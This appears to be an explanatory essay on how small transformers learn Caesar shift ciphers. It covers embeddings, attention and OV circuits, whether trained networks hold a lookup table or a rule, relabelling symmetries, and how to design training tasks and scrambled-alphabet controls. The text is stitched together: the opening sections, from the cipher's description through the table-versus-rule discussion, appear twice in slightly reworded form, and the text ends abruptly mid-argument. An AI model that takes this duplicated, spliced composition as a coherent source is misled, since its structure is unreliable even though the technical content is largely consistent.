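# How Small Transformers Learn Shift Ciphers, and What This Shows About Learned Algorithms

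## Shift ciphers, transformers and the question of learned algorithms

A shift cipher encrypts a message by replacing each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet, wrapping around from "z" to "a". It is usually called the Caesar cipher, after Julius Caesar, who shifted each letter by three places. *Unsupervised Cipher Cracking Using Discrete GANs* (2018) dates his use of it to 58 BCE. The cipher kept messages reasonably safe until the ninth century, when the scholar Al-Kindi showed that counting how often each letter occurs reveals the shift. It offers no security today, because anyone can try every shift in a few minutes.

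The cipher is useful for research on neural networks because its rule is short and completely known, so researchers can train a network on it and then look for the rule inside the network. The networks discussed here are transformers, the design behind current language models, but small enough for a person to inspect every weight (a number adjusted during training).

### The cipher

Number the letters from a = 0 to z = 25. Write p for the number of the plain letter, k for the shift and c for the number of the cipher letter. Then

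c = (p + k) mod 26

where "mod 26" means the remainder after division by 26. To decipher, subtract instead: p = (c − k) mod 26. With k = 3, the word "lazy" works out as follows.

| Plain letter | p | p + 3 | c | Cipher letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l | 11 | 14 | 14 | o |
| a | 0 | 3 | 3 | d |
| z | 25 | 28 | 2 | c |
| y | 24 | 27 | 1 | b |

With k = 3, "lazy" becomes "odcb", and only the last two letters wrap around from the end of the alphabet to the beginning. There are 26 shifts, counting k = 0, which changes nothing. Applying the shift k = 13, known as rot-13, twice restores the original text.

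A general substitution cipher can pair the letters in any order, which allows 26! possible ciphers, about 4 × 10²⁶. In such a cipher, learning that "l" becomes "o" reveals nothing about "a" except that it cannot also become "o". In a shift cipher, the same pair determines the other 25. Because the pairs depend on each other in this way, a shift is a rule rather than a list, and one would hope to find some trace of that dependence in a trained network.

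### One letter through a transformer

Suppose a one-layer transformer has learned to shift letters by 3, and its input is "y". The correct output is "b". The names of the parts below mostly follow *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), which set much of the vocabulary for this kind of work.

A transformer receives tokens, which are entries in a fixed list called the vocabulary. Here each letter is one token, and "y" is entry 24. The token is represented as a one-hot vector, a list of 26 numbers that are all zero except for a 1 in the position for "y". The embedding matrix turns this into a vector of a different length, which amounts to looking up the numbers stored for "y". Most models also add a vector that marks the token's position in the text.

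The result is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector at each position. Every later part of the network reads from this vector and adds its own output to it. Elhage and colleagues describe the stream, which does no processing itself, as a communication channel between layers.

The next step is attention, the only one that moves information between positions. An attention head computes three vectors at each position, called the query, the key and the value. It compares the query at the current position with the keys at the positions available to it, and converts the resulting scores into weights that sum to 1. It then averages the values using those weights, multiplies the result by an output matrix and adds it to the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues point out that this operation has two separable parts. The queries and keys determine how much weight each position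 gets, and the value and output matrices, which together form the OV circuit, determine what the head writes from those positions. If "y" is the only token, its weight is 1, so the head just applies the OV circuit to that position.

The attention layer is followed by the MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small network that acts on each position separately. It consists of two matrices with a non-linear function between them, often one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Some models in this field have no MLP.

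Finally, the unembedding matrix turns the residual stream into 26 scores, one for each possible output letter. These scores are the logits. A function called softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, which gives probabilities. The whole pass, leaving out position vectors and minor details, is:

- x = embedding of the token
- z = x + attention(x)
- h = z + MLP(z)
- logits = unembedding of h
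- probabilities = softmax(logits)

Training means showing the network many examples and adjusting its weights slightly so that the correct letter gets more probability. The network is correct on "y" when "b" has the highest of the 26 logits.

Mahajne and Moldwin (2026), in *Fully Interpretable Minimal Transformers*, trained a complete one-layer transformer whose residual stream is a vector of only two numbers at each position, so one can plot each intermediate state as a point on a plane. Its task was to output the most recent even number whenever a plus sign appeared in a string of numbers, and training took 10 to 15 minutes on a laptop.

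### Letters without an alphabet

The formula treats 24 as a quantity to which one can add 3, but in the vocabulary 24 is only a label that determines which row of the embedding to fetch. *Solving Cryptograms by Designing a Transformer*, a tutorial that builds a Caesar solver by hand, stores the ciphertext "d edb" as 3, 26, 4, 3, 1. The 26 stands for the space, which follows "z" in this numbering even though it isn't a letter.

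One-hot vectors don't encode order either. Any two of them differ in exactly two places, so "a" is as far from "b" as it is from "q". Embeddings usually start as random numbers, so the rows for "a" and "b" are unrelated in an untrained network, and any alphabetical order that appears later comes from training.

Mahajne and Moldwin recorded this kind of change in their model. At step 0, the number tokens were scattered at random. By the end, the even numbers were well separated from one another, the odd numbers were clustered together, and the plus sign was far from both groups. The task required the model to tell even numbers apart but never rewarded it for telling odd numbers apart. The vectors for positions in the text also started in disorder and ended in an ascending line, which helps the model find the most recent even number. For ciphers, this suggests that a network trained on letters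 may learn the order of the alphabet, but there is little reason to expect it to when that order doesn't help with the task.

### Three training tasks

"Training a transformer on a shift cipher" can mean three different things, and which one is meant largely determines what the network needs to learn.

In the fixed-shift task, k is the same in every example and is not included in the input. With k = 3, the correct output for "y" is always "b". There are only 26 different examples.

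In the given-shift task, k varies and the model receives it as a separate token. The correct output for "y, 3" is "b", and for "y, 10" it is "i", because 24 + 10 = 34, which is 8 modulo 26. There are 26 × 26 = 676 combinations of letter and shift, so an experimenter can withhold some from training and test the model on them.

The hidden-shift task also varies k, but the model has to infer it from the text. Given "odcb grj", it should output either the shift, 3, or the plaintext, "lazy dog". It can do this only because English has regularities that the other 25 decodings lack. Another version includes matched pairs in the input. If "o" stands for "l" and "d" for "a", then "b" must stand for "y". One pair is enough to determine the shift, so this version requires no knowledge of English.

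### A table of answers or a rule

Suppose a network trained on the fixed-shift task answers correctly for all 26 letters. It may have learned a lookup table, with "a gives d", "b gives e" and so on stored as separate, unrelated entries, or it may have learned the rule "add 3, wrap at 26". Checking more answers can't show which it learned, because the 26 letters are the only possible inputs.

A lookup table and an algorithm may not be competing descriptions of the network. Recording the 26 logits it produces for each letter gives a 26 by 26 table that completely describes how it responds to single letters, whatever happens inside it. Elhage and colleagues got much larger tables, relating tokens to tokens, when they multiplied out the matrices of one-layer transformers without MLPs. They called such a model "a compressed Chinese room", after the philosopher John Searle's imagined man who answers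 questions in Chinese by following written instructions. They thought that this removed the algorithmic mystery, though it left far too much for anyone to keep in mind. They reserved the comparison with a computer program for two-layer models, in which one head can build on the output of another.

That standard is about depth, so it would classify a one-layer network that shifts letters as a table no matter how its weights were arranged. It does not test whether the table's entries are related to one another, which is the difference that matters for a cipher.

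Here, saying that the network follows a rule implies more than saying that it stores a table. If the network adds 3, the answers for different letters should depend on shared parts, and damaging those parts should spoil many answers at once in a predictable pattern. In a pure table, one could erase the answer for "q" and leave the other 25 intact. A rule should also affect the logits of the wrong letters, so that the runner-up lies at a similar distance from the correct answer whichever letter goes in. There is no reason to expect this from a table of unrelated entries. And once k is an input, a rule gives answers for combinations left out of training, for which a table would have no entries.

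Brevity is a weaker argument for the rule than it looks. "Add 3" is shorter than a list of 26 pairs, but it summarises the outputs of any network that gets them right just as briefly, including one that memorised each pair. A shorter account of the weights would support the rule if it still predicted what happens when someone interferes with them.

A network can also hold a memorised table and a general rule at the same time. The clearest demonstration comes from modular addition, the task of adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by a fixed number. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of all pairs of numbers below 113. It soon answered every training pair correctly but still failed on most of the others. Its accuracy on unseen pairs rose to nearly 100% only after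 roughly 10,000 passes through the data. Their measurements suggest that the network developed a general mechanism while it still held the memorised answers, and that the pressure towards small weights then removed those answers. I take this as good evidence that the distinction between a table and a rule describes a real difference inside a network, at least when there are unseen pairs to reveal it.

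## Shift ciphers, transformers and the question of learned algorithms

A shift cipher encrypts a message by replacing each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet, returning to "a" after "z". It is usually called the Caesar cipher, after Julius Caesar, who shifted each letter by three places; *Unsupervised Cipher Cracking Using Discrete GANs* (2018) dates his use of it to 58 BCE. In the ninth century, the scholar Al-Kindi showed that counting how often each letter occurs can break such a cipher. The cipher is not secure today, because anyone can try all the shifts in a few minutes.

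The cipher is also useful for research on neural networks because its rule is short and completely known. Researchers can train a network on the cipher and then look for the rule inside it. The networks are transformers, the design behind current language models, and are small enough for a person to inspect every weight (the numbers that training adjusts).

### The cipher

Number the letters from a = 0 to z = 25. Write p for the number of the plain letter, k for the shift and c for the number of the cipher letter. Then

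c = (p + k) mod 26

where "mod 26" means the remainder after division by 26. To decipher, subtract instead: p = (c − k) mod 26. With k = 3, the word "lazy" works out as follows.

| Plain letter | p | p + 3 | c | Cipher letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l | 11 | 14 | 14 | o |
| a | 0 | 3 | 3 | d |
| z | 25 | 28 | 2 | c |
| y | 24 | 27 | 1 | b |

With k = 3, "lazy" becomes "odcb", and only its last two letters wrap around from the end of the alphabet to the beginning. There are 26 shifts, counting k = 0, which changes nothing. The shift k = 13 is called rot-13, and applying it twice restores the original text.

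A general substitution cipher can replace the alphabet with any reordering of it, which allows 26! possibilities, or about 4 × 10²⁶. If we know that "l" becomes "o" in such a cipher, all we know about "a" is that it does not also become "o". In a shift cipher, the same pair determines the other 25. This dependence between pairs makes a shift a single rule rather than a list of 26 separate pairs, and we would hope to find some trace of it in a trained network.

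### One letter through a transformer

Suppose a one-layer transformer has learned to shift letters by 3 and receives the letter "y". The correct output is "b". The names of the parts below mostly follow *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021).

A transformer receives tokens, which are entries in a fixed list called the vocabulary. Here each letter is one token, and "y" is entry 24. The token is represented as a one-hot vector of 26 numbers, with a 1 in the position for "y" and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying this vector by the embedding matrix gives the row of numbers stored for "y". Many models also add a vector that marks the token's position in the text.

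The result is the starting value of the residual stream, the vector the network updates at each position. Every later part of the network reads this vector and adds its output to it. Elhage and colleagues describe the stream, which does no processing itself, as a communication channel between layers.

Attention comes next, and is the only step that moves information between positions. An attention head computes a query, a key and a value vector at each position. It compares the query at the current position with the keys at the positions available to it, and converts the resulting scores into weights that sum to 1. Then it averages the values using those weights, multiplies the average by an output matrix and adds the result to the residual stream. The queries and keys determine how much weight each position gets, while the value and output matrices, which together form the OV circuit, determine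 what the head writes from those positions. If "y" is the only token, its weight is always 1, so the head just applies the OV circuit to that token's vector.

The MLP (multilayer perceptron) comes after attention and is a small network that acts on each position separately. It consists of two matrices with a non-linear function between them, often one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Some models in this field have no MLP.

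Finally, the unembedding matrix turns the residual stream into 26 scores, one for each possible output letter. These scores are the logits. A function called softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, which gives probabilities. The whole pass, leaving out position vectors and minor details, is:

- x = embedding of the token
- z = x + attention(x)
- h = z + MLP(z)
- logits = unembedding of h
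- probabilities = softmax(logits)

Training on many examples gradually adjusts the network's weights to give the correct letter more probability. For "y", the network is correct when "b" has the highest of the 26 logits.

The vectors can be very small. In *Fully Interpretable Minimal Transformers*, Mahajne and Moldwin (2026) trained a complete one-layer transformer whose residual stream holds only two numbers per position, so one can plot each intermediate state as a point on a page. Its task was to output the most recent even number whenever a plus sign appeared in a string of numbers, and training took 10 to 15 minutes on a laptop.

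### Letters without an alphabet

The formula treats 24 as a quantity that can be added to 3, but the 24 in the vocabulary is only a label that picks out a row of the embedding and has no other effect. For example, *Solving Cryptograms by Designing a Transformer*, a tutorial that builds a Caesar solver by hand, stores the ciphertext "d edb" as 3, 26, 4, 3, 1. Here 26 stands for the space, although a space is not the letter after "z".

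One-hot vectors carry no order either. Any two of them differ in exactly two places, so "a" is as far from "b" as it is from "q". Embeddings usually start as random numbers, so the rows for "a" and "b" are unrelated in an untrained network. Any alphabetical order that appears in the network later comes from training.

Mahajne and Moldwin recorded this kind of change in their model. At step 0 the tokens were scattered at random. By the end the even numbers were well separated from one another, the odd numbers were bunched together, and the plus sign was far from both groups. The task required the model to distinguish even numbers from one another, but not odd numbers. The position vectors also started in disorder and ended in an ascending line, which helps with finding the *most recent* even number. For ciphers, this suggests that a network trained on letters may learn the order of the alphabet,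 but there is little reason to expect it to do so if that order is of no use in the task.

### Three training tasks

"Training a transformer on a shift cipher" can mean three different things, and the choice among them largely determines what training pushes the network to learn.

In the fixed-shift task, k is the same in every example and is not part of the input. With k = 3, the correct output for "y" is always "b". There are only 26 different examples.

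In the given-shift task, the shift k varies and is given to the model as a separate token. The correct output for "y, 3" is "b", while for "y, 10" it is "i", because y is 24 (counting from a = 0) and 24 + 10 = 34, which becomes 8 after subtracting 26. There are 26 × 26 = 676 combinations of letter and shift, so an experimenter can leave some out of training and test the model on them.

The hidden-shift task also varies k, but the model must infer it from the ciphertext. Given "odcb grj", the model should output either the shift, 3, or the plaintext, "lazy dog". This is possible only because the other 25 decodings violate regularities of English. A different version includes matched pairs in the input. If the input pairs "o" with "l" and "d" with "a", then "b" must stand for "y". This version requires no knowledge of English, since one pair is enough to determine the shift.

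### A table of answers or a rule

A network trained on the fixed-shift task may answer correctly for all 26 letters in either of two ways. It may hold a lookup table, with "a gives d", "b gives e" and so on stored as separate, unrelated entries, or it may hold the rule "add 3, wrap at 26". Checking more answers can't distinguish the two, because the 26 letters are the only possible inputs.

The two descriptions may not compete, because some table always exists. If we feed in each letter and write down the 26 logits, the resulting 26 by 26 table completely describes how the network responds to single letters, whatever happens inside it. Elhage and colleagues got much larger tables, relating tokens to tokens, when they multiplied out the matrices of one-layer transformers without MLPs. They called such a model "a compressed Chinese room", after the philosopher John Searle's thought experiment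 about a man who answers questions in Chinese by following written instructions. They thought that multiplying out the matrices removed the algorithmic mystery, though the tables were far too large for anyone to keep in mind. They reserved the comparison with a computer program for two-layer models, in which one head can build on the output of another.

That standard is about depth, so a one-layer network of this type would count as a table no matter how its weights were arranged. It leaves out whether the table's entries are related to one another, which is the difference that matters for a cipher.

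The claim that the network has learned a rule implies more than the claim that it has learned a table. If the network adds 3, it should use shared parts to compute the answers for different letters, so damaging those parts should cause predictable errors on many letters at once. If it only stores a table, one could erase the answer for "q" and leave the other 25 intact. Under the rule, the wrong letter with the highest logit should also be a similar distance from the correct answer for every input letter, but a table of unrelated entries gives no reason to expect this. When k is also an input, a rule gives answers for combinations of letter and k left out of training, while a table has no entries for them.

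The brevity of "add 3" is weaker evidence than it seems that a network uses that rule. "Add 3" is shorter than a list of 26 pairs, but it summarises the outputs of any network that gets them right, including one that memorised them individually. A shorter account of the weights would support the rule if it still predicted what happens when someone alters them.

A network can also combine a memorised table with a general rule. The clearest demonstration comes from modular addition, the task of adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by a fixed number. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of all pairs of numbers below 113. It soon answered every training pair correctly but still did badly on the rest. Its accuracy on unseen pairs climbed to nearly 100% only after roughly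 10,000 passes through the data. Their measurements suggest that the network developed a general rule while it still held the memorised answers, and that a training penalty on large weights then removed those answers. The distinction between a table and a rule therefore seems to describe a real difference inside a network, at least when there are unseen pairs to reveal it.

### Direct and borrowed evidence

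Few studies train transformers on shift ciphers, and most related work measures the models' answers without examining their internal workings. Shen and Smith (2025), in *ALICE*, date neural work on substitution ciphers from 2018 and judge it limited in scope and generally hard to interpret. Their own transformer, built for general substitution ciphers, fitted its training data but failed on new ciphers when trained on 1,000 different ones, and succeeded when trained on 1,500. They also probed its layers and found signs that the early ones rely on letter frequencies and the later ones on words. However, alphabetical order doesn't help solve an arbitrary substitution, so studying such a network reveals little about how transformers learn to add k.

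*Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) uses a task closer to the shift cipher itself. It reports on transformers of 62,000 to 3 billion parameters, trained from scratch on short strings of letters, with rotation by 13 as one of two basic operations. The evidence concerns the text the models produce, not their circuits (the particular weights that carry out a computation).

Korrapati, Mendoza and colleagues (2025), in *Can Transformers Break Encryption Schemes via In-Context Learning?*, gave a 9.5-million-parameter transformer pairs of matching cipher and plain letters and had it decode the next letter. They tested general substitution ciphers and the Vigenère cipher, which shifts each letter by an amount set by a repeating keyword. For the substitution ciphers, they argue convincingly that 26! keys are too many to memorise, and conclude that the model has learned a decryption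 algorithm. But one of their baselines only stores the pairs in the prompt and looks them up, and the transformer's accuracy rose at a similar rate and ended only slightly higher. The scores are too close to show how much of the model's own method is a lookup.

The closest thing to a direct study of a fixed shift is a small one, Liu's blog post *Bigram 1* (January 2026). Liu trained a single attention layer with no MLP to always move one place forward on a ring of ten tokens. Representing each token with two numbers was enough for a perfect score, and different starting weights led to different embeddings that worked equally well. In a course exercise, *From Zero to (Mechanistic) Interpretability* (2025), a one-layer transformer learned to reverse a string of digits and add 1 to each, modulo 4. Switching off its MLP cut accuracy from 100% to about 18%. That network evidently relied on its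 MLP, but Liu's result shows that adding 1 on a ring doesn't require one.

*Why does Claude Speak Byzantine Music Notation?* (2025) suggests, but only as a plausible guess, that a single attention head could hold a common Caesar shift. There seems to be no published circuit analysis of a transformer trained to shift the full 26-letter alphabet.

Work on modular addition fills much of the gap, because the given-shift task *is* modular addition, with the letter and the shift as the two numbers and 26 as the modulus. Nanda and colleagues traced the computation through the weights of their network and then checked their account by removing parts of the network, which is far more than anyone has done for a cipher. The match is not perfect, because their modulus, 113, is prime, as were the others they tried, while 26 is 2 × 13. The cipher also has only 676 pairs of letter and shift, compared with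 12,769 pairs of numbers below 113, so training on 30% of the cipher's pairs would mean about 203 examples (a calculation, not an experimental result). The fixed-shift task is even less similar, because it has a single input and the network never has to combine two numbers.

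## Choosing a training task that can tell a rule from a table

The fixed-shift task has only 26 test cases. A more serious weakness is that, for a network with ordinary random initial weights, learning a Caesar cipher is the same problem as learning a randomly scrambled alphabet, with the letters relabeled. The argument below derives this for ciphers and is not a published finding, although closely related results have published proofs.

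### Renaming the output letters

Suppose the embedding and unembedding are separate matrices ("untied"), and every row of the unembedding starts as independent random numbers from the same distribution. Let cipher A be the shift by 3, and let cipher B be any substitution, such as one that sends "a" to "q".

1. List the answers of both ciphers side by side. A sends "a" to "d" and B sends "a" to "q", so the renaming turns "d" into "q", and so on for all 26 letters. Both ciphers use each letter exactly once as an answer, so the renaming is just a reordering of the alphabet.
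2. Take an untrained network and make a copy with the rows of the unembedding reordered in the same way, so that the row that scored "d" now scores "q". For every input, the copy gives "q" the logit that the original gives "d". The copy's error on B therefore equals the original's error on A.
3. Training adjusts each weight according to how the error changes with it. The errors match for every setting of the weights, so the adjustments match too. After one step, and after every later step, the copy is still the original with its rows reordered.
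4. Because the rows began as independent draws from one distribution, the reordered start is exactly as likely as the original one.

Any learning curve is therefore as likely on the scrambled alphabet as on the Caesar cipher. This is true on average over random starts, but two runs from the same start can have different curves.

If the training letters are also drawn uniformly, swapping any two input letters together with their answers leaves the task unchanged. Every ordering of the letters is then equally likely to appear in the trained weights. If a network happened to arrange its letters around a circle, alphabetical order would be one of 25!/2 (about 7.8 × 10²⁴) equally likely circular orders, where orders that differ only in starting point or direction count as the same.

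Even if a fixed shift and a scramble are equally hard to learn, the weights may not hold a plain list. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) distinguishes associative memory, where items have arbitrary vectors and the weight matrices store which items go together, from geometric memory, where the vectors themselves form a global pattern. It reports that models tend to develop geometric memory without any obvious pressure to do so. A tidy circle in a fixed-shift network is therefore weak evidence of a Caesar rule, since a network trained on a scramble could form a circle just as easily.

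Mohamadi, Li and colleagues (2024) give the closest published proof in *Why Do You Grok?* They show that learning modular addition is "exactly the same difficulty" as learning any version of it with the inputs and outputs renamed. Their proof covers two-layer networks that square their hidden values, and they say the result holds broadly. It also extends to weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and to Adam, a common training method that scales each weight's adjustment separately.

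Two papers prove related results for simplified transformers. A lemma in *Generalization or Hallucination?* (2025) shows that renaming tokens rearranges the training updates to the attention weights correspondingly. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) proves that weights unaffected by renaming at the start of training stay unaffected throughout. For the cipher, the four steps above involve only the unembedding, so they hold for any layers beneath it.

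### Tied embeddings and cycles

Many language models tie the input and output embedding matrices, so one vector represents "d" in both roles. Renaming "d" as an output therefore renames it as an input too, which preserves the pattern of cycles produced by applying the cipher repeatedly. With k = 3, "a" goes to "d", "g", "j" and so on through all 26 letters before returning to "a". With k = 2, it returns after visiting only 13 letters.

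In general, the number of cycles is the greatest common divisor of k and 26. The counts below are calculations.

| Shift | Cycles | Shifts of this kind | Substitutions with the same cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 0 | 26 letters that stay put | 1 | 1 |
| odd k except 13 | one cycle of 26 | 12 | about 1.6 × 10²⁵ |
| even k except 0 | two cycles of 13 | 12 | about 1.2 × 10²⁴ |
| k = 13 | thirteen pairs | 1 | about 7.9 × 10¹² |

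With uniformly drawn letters, k = 3 is exactly as hard for a tied network to learn as k = 5, or as any scramble that forms a single cycle of 26. Shifts of k = 2 or k = 13, which form shorter cycles, may be easier or harder. Alphabetical order still has no effect, because the training data contains only the cycles.

Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) make the closest published argument to this one in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*. They point out that when a task relies on fixed relations between tokens, only renamings that preserve those relations leave it unchanged. Their example divides the tokens into disjoint pairs, as rot-13 does. In their idealised attention-only model, all the memorised pairs are held in a single direction in the output weights, which swaps each token for its partner. A learned rot-13 could therefore look very simple inside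 such a network even though the thirteen pairs were arbitrary.

### What letter frequencies change

If the training letters are drawn from English text, "e" will be common and "z" rare. The main result still holds for an untied network, because renaming the outputs doesn't change how often each input occurs. The network will learn common letters sooner on both a Caesar cipher and a scramble. But the input letters are no longer interchangeable, so the trained vectors may reflect how common each letter is.

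In a tied network, shifts with the same cycle lengths are not equivalent when some letters are more common than others. The shift k = 3 sends "e" to "h", while k = 5 sends it to the much rarer "j", so common and rare letters come in a different order around the cycle.

Letter frequencies carry no information about alphabetical order. For example, the frequencies of "d", "e" and "f" don't show that these letters are adjacent. Renaming every letter while keeping its frequency would not change training. Uniformly distributed letters are better for most experiments because they remove a source of structure unrelated to the shift.

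### A withheld letter

Leaving some letters out of training is not a good way to expose a table, because an untied network has no way to learn which answers belong to those letters. Suppose it learns k = 3 without ever seeing "q" or "v", whose correct answers are "t" and "y". The embedding row for "q" gets no useful adjustment, so it stays random or, under weight decay, shrinks towards zero. "T" and "y" never occur as correct answers, so swapping them would change no training example. The network is therefore as likely to answer "y" as "t" when tested on "q". This symmetry implies that with m letters withheld, its average accuracy on them can't exceed 1 in m. It may well be lower, because every training example pushes down the scores of the missing answers.

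If only one letter is missing, a person who knows that ciphers are one-to-one could find its answer by elimination, without knowing the shift.

With tied embeddings, a network might still get a held-out letter right. If the pair that encrypts "q" is left out, the other 25 pairs form a chain from "t" to "q", and a network that spaced this chain evenly around a circle would correctly map "q" to "t". There seems to be no published test of this. Success would show a tendency toward regular geometry, which would complete a scrambled cycle equally well.

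Copying, the shift k = 0, shows how hard unseen letters can be. Boix-Adserà, Saremi and colleagues (2023), in *When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?*, studied a model that learns to output "A" for "A" and "B" for "B" and must then output "D" for "D", a symbol absent from training. The model had tied embeddings and only attention heads, with no path around them. They proved that as the embedding dimension grows, early training stops reducing the error on the unseen symbol. This happens because the updates act along the training symbols' embedding vectors, and in a high-dimensional space the new symbol's vector is almost perpendicular to all of them. The proof covers only the start of training, but copying also failed in their experiments as the embedding dimension grew.

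Adding one trainable number per head, which lets the head pass its input through unchanged, repairs the failure. This repair could not work for k = 3. A matrix that stays the same under every renaming has one value along its diagonal and another everywhere else, a fact that *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) uses in its proof. Such a matrix can represent "the same letter" or "a different letter", but not "three letters later".

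Transformers can handle unseen symbols when only the relations within the input matter. Boix-Adserà and colleagues prove that a wide enough transformer, given enough varied data, can learn to tell whether two symbols are the same, even for symbols it hasn't seen. They also prove that ordinary MLPs can't, because on average their output is the same for any unseen symbols. A cipher is a different kind of task because the correct output depends on which letter is in the input.

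### A withheld pair

In the given-shift task, an experimenter can leave out the combination "y, 3" while both "y" and the shift 3 remain in training with other partners. The rest of the table then contains evidence about the missing answer:

- "y, 2" and "x, 3" both give "a".
- "y, 5" and "x, 6" both give "d".
- "x, 4" gives "b".

In the visible entries, "y" with a given shift gives the same answer as "x" with the next shift, so "y, 3" should give "b". The table alone determines a circular order for both the letters and the shifts, so alphabetical order isn't needed.

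Experiments have shown that networks can use such evidence. *Grokking* (2022) trained networks on tables of this kind, using abstract symbols that carried no information about their order, and found that the networks could fill in the empty slots for a variety of operations, sometimes long after fitting the training data. A lookup table could not do this, so testing on held-out pairs can distinguish a rule from a table, which testing on held-out letters can't do.

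### Setting up the experiment

The fixed-shift task gives the smallest networks and the easiest weights to read, so it is still useful for studying how a network *can* store a shift. The given-shift task is much better for showing that a network has learned a rule. The hidden-shift task also requires the network to find k, and its training data need more care. Musat and colleagues prove that once a model has memorised common associations, the mechanism that reads answers from the context receives a learning signal only from the examples those associations get wrong. If k = 3 made up 90% of the training text, extrapolating from their model to ciphers suggests that this signal would fall to roughly a tenth. Drawing all 26 shifts equally often avoids this.

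Untied embeddings are better for a first experiment because the relabelling argument then applies in full and the input and output vectors can be examined separately. Tying the embeddings uses fewer weights and is closer to common practice, but it requires comparing shifts with matching cycles. A tied network with residual connections also tends to copy its input at the start of training, because each vector usually scores highest against itself.

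The held-out pairs must leave every letter and every shift in training with several partners. Withholding all 26 pairs for k = 7 would leave the token for 7 untrained and recreate the problem of the withheld letter. If the same tokens stand for letters and shifts, "d, 5" and "f, 3" are the same two numbers in a different order, so one should withhold both or neither.

It is harder to decide how many pairs to withhold. In *Grokking*, the training time needed rises rapidly as the share of pairs in training falls. *Exploring Grokking* (2024) found, with modulus 97, that accuracy on unseen pairs rises almost as fast as training accuracy when 75% or 90% of the table is in training. Mohamadi and colleagues derive a requirement that grows roughly as n^(5/3) for a table of n × n pairs, and used twice that number in their experiments. Doubling n^(5/3) gives about 456 pairs, or 67% of the table, for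 n = 26, and 41% for n = 113 (both calculated here). Nanda and colleagues succeeded with only 30% at n = 113, so a smaller share can be enough, but the formula suggests that a small alphabet needs a larger share. Withholding 8 letters for each shift would leave 468 pairs for training and 208 for testing, which seems a reasonable start.

A 26-letter alphabet keeps the task a real cipher. Adding three punctuation marks gives a prime size, 29, so that repeating any non-zero shift passes through every symbol before returning to the start. This also brings the task closer to the published work on modular addition. With 26 letters, a network could learn only part of the rule, such as whether the answer's position in the alphabet is odd or even, and score above chance without adding correctly. There seems to be no published comparison of 26 with a prime size, so it would be worth running both.

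Weight decay treats all letters alike, so it gives the network no information about the alphabet. It is useful mainly because it can favour a general solution over memorised answers. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) trace late generalisation to a mismatch in how training error and test error depend on the overall size of the weights. They eliminated the delay on arithmetic tasks. Mohamadi and colleagues also shortened the delay by starting from smaller weights, though training became harder. However, strong decay may itself produce some of the neat structure that a researcher later finds. I would train with and without it, and compare the weights only between networks that pass the held-out test.

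### The scrambled-alphabet control

A control should remove the rule and leave everything else in place. The obvious scramble, a single random substitution applied to all the answers in the full given-shift table, does not remove the rule, because the relation between the shifts survives under new names. Mohamadi and colleagues' result implies that an untied network will find this table no harder than the original and should fill in the missing pairs equally well. The scrambled table is still useful for checking the set-up. If the average results differ from those on the ordinary alphabet, information about letter order has leaked in somewhere, perhaps through embeddings that did not start at random. With tied embeddings, one must rename the letters as inputs as well as outputs to keep the two tables equivalent.

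The control that tests for a rule gives each shift its own random substitution, so each token from 0 to 25 selects an unrelated scrambled alphabet. The table still has 676 entries, and each shift still uses every letter once, but the answers for one shift don't help predict those for another. If 8 letters are withheld per shift, each missing answer is equally likely to be any of the 8 unused letters, so no method can average more than 1/8, or 12.5%, on the withheld pairs. A network that fits the training pairs from both tables but scores near 100% on the withheld pairs from the real cipher must be using the relation between shifts.

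The hidden-shift task needs a similar comparison, with random substitutions in place of shifts, so that one matched pair no longer determines the other 25. English text would make the difference harder to see. Korrapati and colleagues found high accuracy even on cipher letters that had not appeared in the prompt, which they attribute to the model having learned how often English letters occur. Drawing letters uniformly removes that clue, so only the network trained on shifts should be able to decode a letter it has not yet seen paired.

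## How the weights store one fixed shift

Adding 3 modulo 26 looks like a job for the non-linear part of a network, because the answer rises as far as "z" and then drops to "a". That drop matters only to a network that receives each letter as a single number. A transformer receives a one-hot vector, and a shift by 3 just moves the 1 to a new place, from position 24 to position 1 in the case of "y". A 26 by 26 matrix of zeros and ones does this for every letter, including the ones that wrap. Matrix multiplication is linear, so a fixed shift needs no MLP. An embedding E, one linear map M and an unembedding U are enough:

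logits = U M E x

where x is the one-hot vector of the input letter. Multiplying the three matrices together gives the 26 by 26 logit table. Any other substitution also just moves the 1 to a new place, so linearity is no sign of a rule.

*From Zero to (Mechanistic) Interpretability* calls adding 1 modulo 4 effectively non-linear and credits the MLP with it. The operation is linear for one-hot tokens, although the trained network did depend on its MLP. The post's worked example suggests that the MLP did only part of the work. Two of the four output positions shown already ranked the right digit first before the MLP acted, with probabilities of 99.6% and 86%, and the MLP corrected the other two. The network had only four numbers per position to hold both a digit and its place in the string, and some outputs drew on two input digits at once. The MLP may therefore have been clearing up mixed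 signals as much as adding 1.

### Two layouts

In the simplest layout, the network reads a letter and gives the answer at the same position. The residual stream carries the letter's vector straight to the unembedding, and the attention head adds its output to that vector, so M is the identity matrix plus the head's OV matrix. With untied embeddings, the network may not need the head. Elhage and colleagues note that a transformer with no layers has logits U E x, and that product can already represent any substitution. An experimenter should therefore not assume that the shift is stored in the attention head.

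The other layout puts the plaintext after the ciphertext, as in "odcb", a separator, then "lazy", and the network predicts the plaintext letter by letter. To predict "z", it must find "c". In a four-letter message, the matching ciphertext letter is always four places behind the position where the network makes its prediction. The head's queries and keys locate that letter, and its OV circuit shifts it. The residual stream at the predicting position now carries the previous plaintext letter, which doesn't help predict the next one if the letters are random, so the shift has to come through the head.

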